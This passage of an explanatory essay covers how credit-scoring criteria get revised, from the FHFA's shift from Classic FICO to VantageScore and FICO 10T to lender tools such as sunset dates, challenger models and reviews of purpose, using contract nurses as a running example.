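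Lack of data was another obstacle. Lenders and investors wanted to see how the new scores would have rated past loans before using them to set prices. They got these figures for VantageScore in July 2024. FICO, which also sells the score due for replacement, did not agree to release the figures for FICO 10T until December 2025, and National Mortgage Professional's *Inclusive Credit Scoring Nears Reality After FICO, FHFA Strike Agreement* (2025) describes the delay as a major obstacle. The FICO 10T figures came out in July 2026 and cover loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought from 2013 to 2025. Selective labels limit these figures too, because records of past loans cannot show how people whom Classic FICO kept out of the market would have repaid. The new scores are supposed to help some of those people.

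In July 2025 the agency dropped its plan to make all lenders switch together and let them choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore. About 50 lenders took part in a pilot from May 2026. By the end of August, more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac packaged used VantageScore, according to The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* (2026). In September every approved lender could use it, and that month 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software carried a VantageScore, as Liezel Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*. The two percentages measure different things, because an application can carry the score without leading to a loan that depends on it, but adoption was clearly quick once the rules allowed it.

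FICO 10T is to follow, and FHFA's target dates are December 2027 for a pilot and September 2028 for general use, almost six years after the score's approval. In *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, Baynes (2026) links this timetable to the retirement of Classic FICO, for which FHFA had announced no date as of October 2026. Informative Research (2026), a company that sells credit reports to lenders, says that Classic FICO is still required for mortgages underwritten by hand.

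Letting lenders choose a scoring model made the change possible, but it creates a new risk. Once quotes an executive at a large mortgage lender describing borrowers with a FICO score of around 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that can save them thousands of dollars. Other borrowers, especially those with long credit records, can score lower on the new model. Lenders may choose the model loan by loan. If they usually deliver the higher score, a 700 will come to mean a riskier borrower than it did when there was no choice, much as a 620 did in the subprime market. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, will accept both new models from January 2027. Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026) reports that the FHA takes the lowest score when a lender submits more than one. The agency is also keeping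 its old minimum scores, which in effect sets a different cut-off for each model if the two give the same person different scores.

This is an extreme case because thousands of firms had built their systems around one score. A lender that wants to correct its own model for 300 nurses has far fewer people to persuade. The long wait did give investors time to check the new scores against more than a decade of loans.

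### When nobody remembers why

Someone who questions a criterion needs to know why it is there. Suppose the analyst who added a credit model's job-change variable left six years ago and recorded only that it improved accuracy. Nobody can tell whether she considered contract workers, who change jobs often. The variable will probably stay, because removing it feels risky and nobody has to justify keeping it.

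Skill can also disappear. An officer who has assessed a few hundred irregular incomes herself can tell when a contract nurse's score looks wrong, but someone who has only confirmed scores has nothing to compare them with. A lender that replaces its experienced officers with people who only confirm scores may save money for years and then find, as in 2020, that it needs the experienced officers again.

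The evidence that loan officers and underwriters lose their skills is indirect. Air France 447 shows that pilots can lack practice when they suddenly need it, but a loan officer usually has more than a few minutes to decide. Khoei found that underwriters were scarce, but nobody tested whether they had become worse at the job. Rajan and colleagues show that lenders stopped using soft information, but officers might still have been able to gather it if anyone had paid them to. The loss of records is better documented, as the gaps at Earnest and Credit2B show.

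### One model or thousands of habits

Human judgement can be harder to revise than a model. Once Earnest decided to drop its green-card rule, the change applied to every applicant from a known date. Suppose that 2,000 loan officers distrust people who change jobs often. Head office can send them a memo telling them not to hold this against contract nurses. If a quarter of the officers ignore it and each sees ten such nurses a year, 5,000 nurses a year are still judged the old way, and head office may not be able to tell which officers are responsible. At the retail chain, supervisors kept underrating women's potential even after the women had outperformed the men.

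People adapted faster than models did in the pandemic study, but the task there was different. In 2020 an underwriter could read about layoffs in the morning and lend more cautiously that afternoon, without anyone telling her to give up a belief. The lender could not revise its model in the same way because nobody yet knew the right new weights. When the lender does know what to change, as with a rule it has decided to drop, the model is much quicker to correct than an underwriter. However, a bad update also reaches every applicant in a day.

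### What it takes to change each part

How hard a criterion is to revise depends on which part of the system has to change. The times below are rough guesses for a lender that owns its model.

| Part | A change that would help the nurses | What the lender needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Raise it from 10% to just over 20% | A new number | Hours |
| Policy rule | Send contract nurses to a reviewer whatever their score | A definition of a contract nurse and a legal check | Days or weeks |
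| Input | Ask when each contract ends and whether another follows | A new question, then loans old enough to show who repaid | One to three years |
| Predicted outcome | Predict hardship as well as default | Agreement on what hardship is, and records of it | Years, if ever |

The cut-off is the easiest to change but the worst choice here. If the lender raised it to just over 20%, it would also approve everyone else with a predicted risk between 10% and 20%, and most of them may really be that risky. The policy rule is more targeted and could start next week. But such rules accumulate, and after ten years a lender may have 60 of them, including some that correct faults in a model it no longer uses.

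Adding an input for whether an applicant has another contract lined up deals with the cause of the error, since the model can then distinguish a nurse between contracts from someone who keeps losing jobs. But old loan files don't record this information, so the lender has to wait for new loans to mature to learn how it relates to repayment. Removing an input is quicker, though related variables may reproduce its effect.

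The predicted outcome is usually the hardest to change because everything else depends on it. Some changes are technically simple. A lender that has kept records of payment dates could move from a 30-day to a 90-day definition of default in about a week, but it would also need a new cut-off. A group with a 12% risk of being 30 days late might have only a 7% risk of being 90 days late, so it would pass the old cut-off of 10% even though its members had not changed. The average loss per default would probably be higher too, since defaults under the new definition are more serious. Changing the outcome to something like hardship would also mean reconsidering the lender's purpose, which cannot be settled by retraining the model.

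### Expiry dates, rival models and reviews of purpose

Lenders can make revision less dependent on one persistent clerk by setting sunset dates, on which a rule or model lapses unless someone renews it. If the penalty for job changes expires in December 2027, somebody has to argue for keeping it, whereas today the clerk has to argue for removing it. A committee can still renew everything with little review. Setting a deadline also does not create a replacement, as the repeated postponements in the mortgage market showed. Sunset dates therefore suit policy rules better than whole models, since a lender can drop a rule and keep lending.

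A challenger model is a rival that runs alongside the current one. In the cautious version, it scores every application but decides none. This is cheap and shows which model better predicts defaults among the people who got loans. It can't show whether the nurses would default if the current model refuses them all, so the challenger has to decide a random share of real applications. The car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied did something like this when it gave half of its applications to an algorithm. That is the best evidence that such a comparison can produce a clear answer, though it took about 140,000 loans, and default rates did not diverge for two years. A lender should also decide in advance what result would count as good enough.

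A challenger model usually competes to predict the same outcome, so it can't show that the outcome is the wrong one. A lender needs a scheduled review of purpose for that, where people ask whether default is still what they want to predict, whose losses they count when setting the cut-off and who keeps getting refused. There is little evidence that such reviews work in lending, and the retail chain's calibration meetings, a comparable process, rarely changed a rating. A review has a better chance of working if it brings in information that the model's owners don't have. For example, the clerk who took the nurses' calls could attend, and the lender could telephone 50 people it refused the year before to ask what its model had missed.
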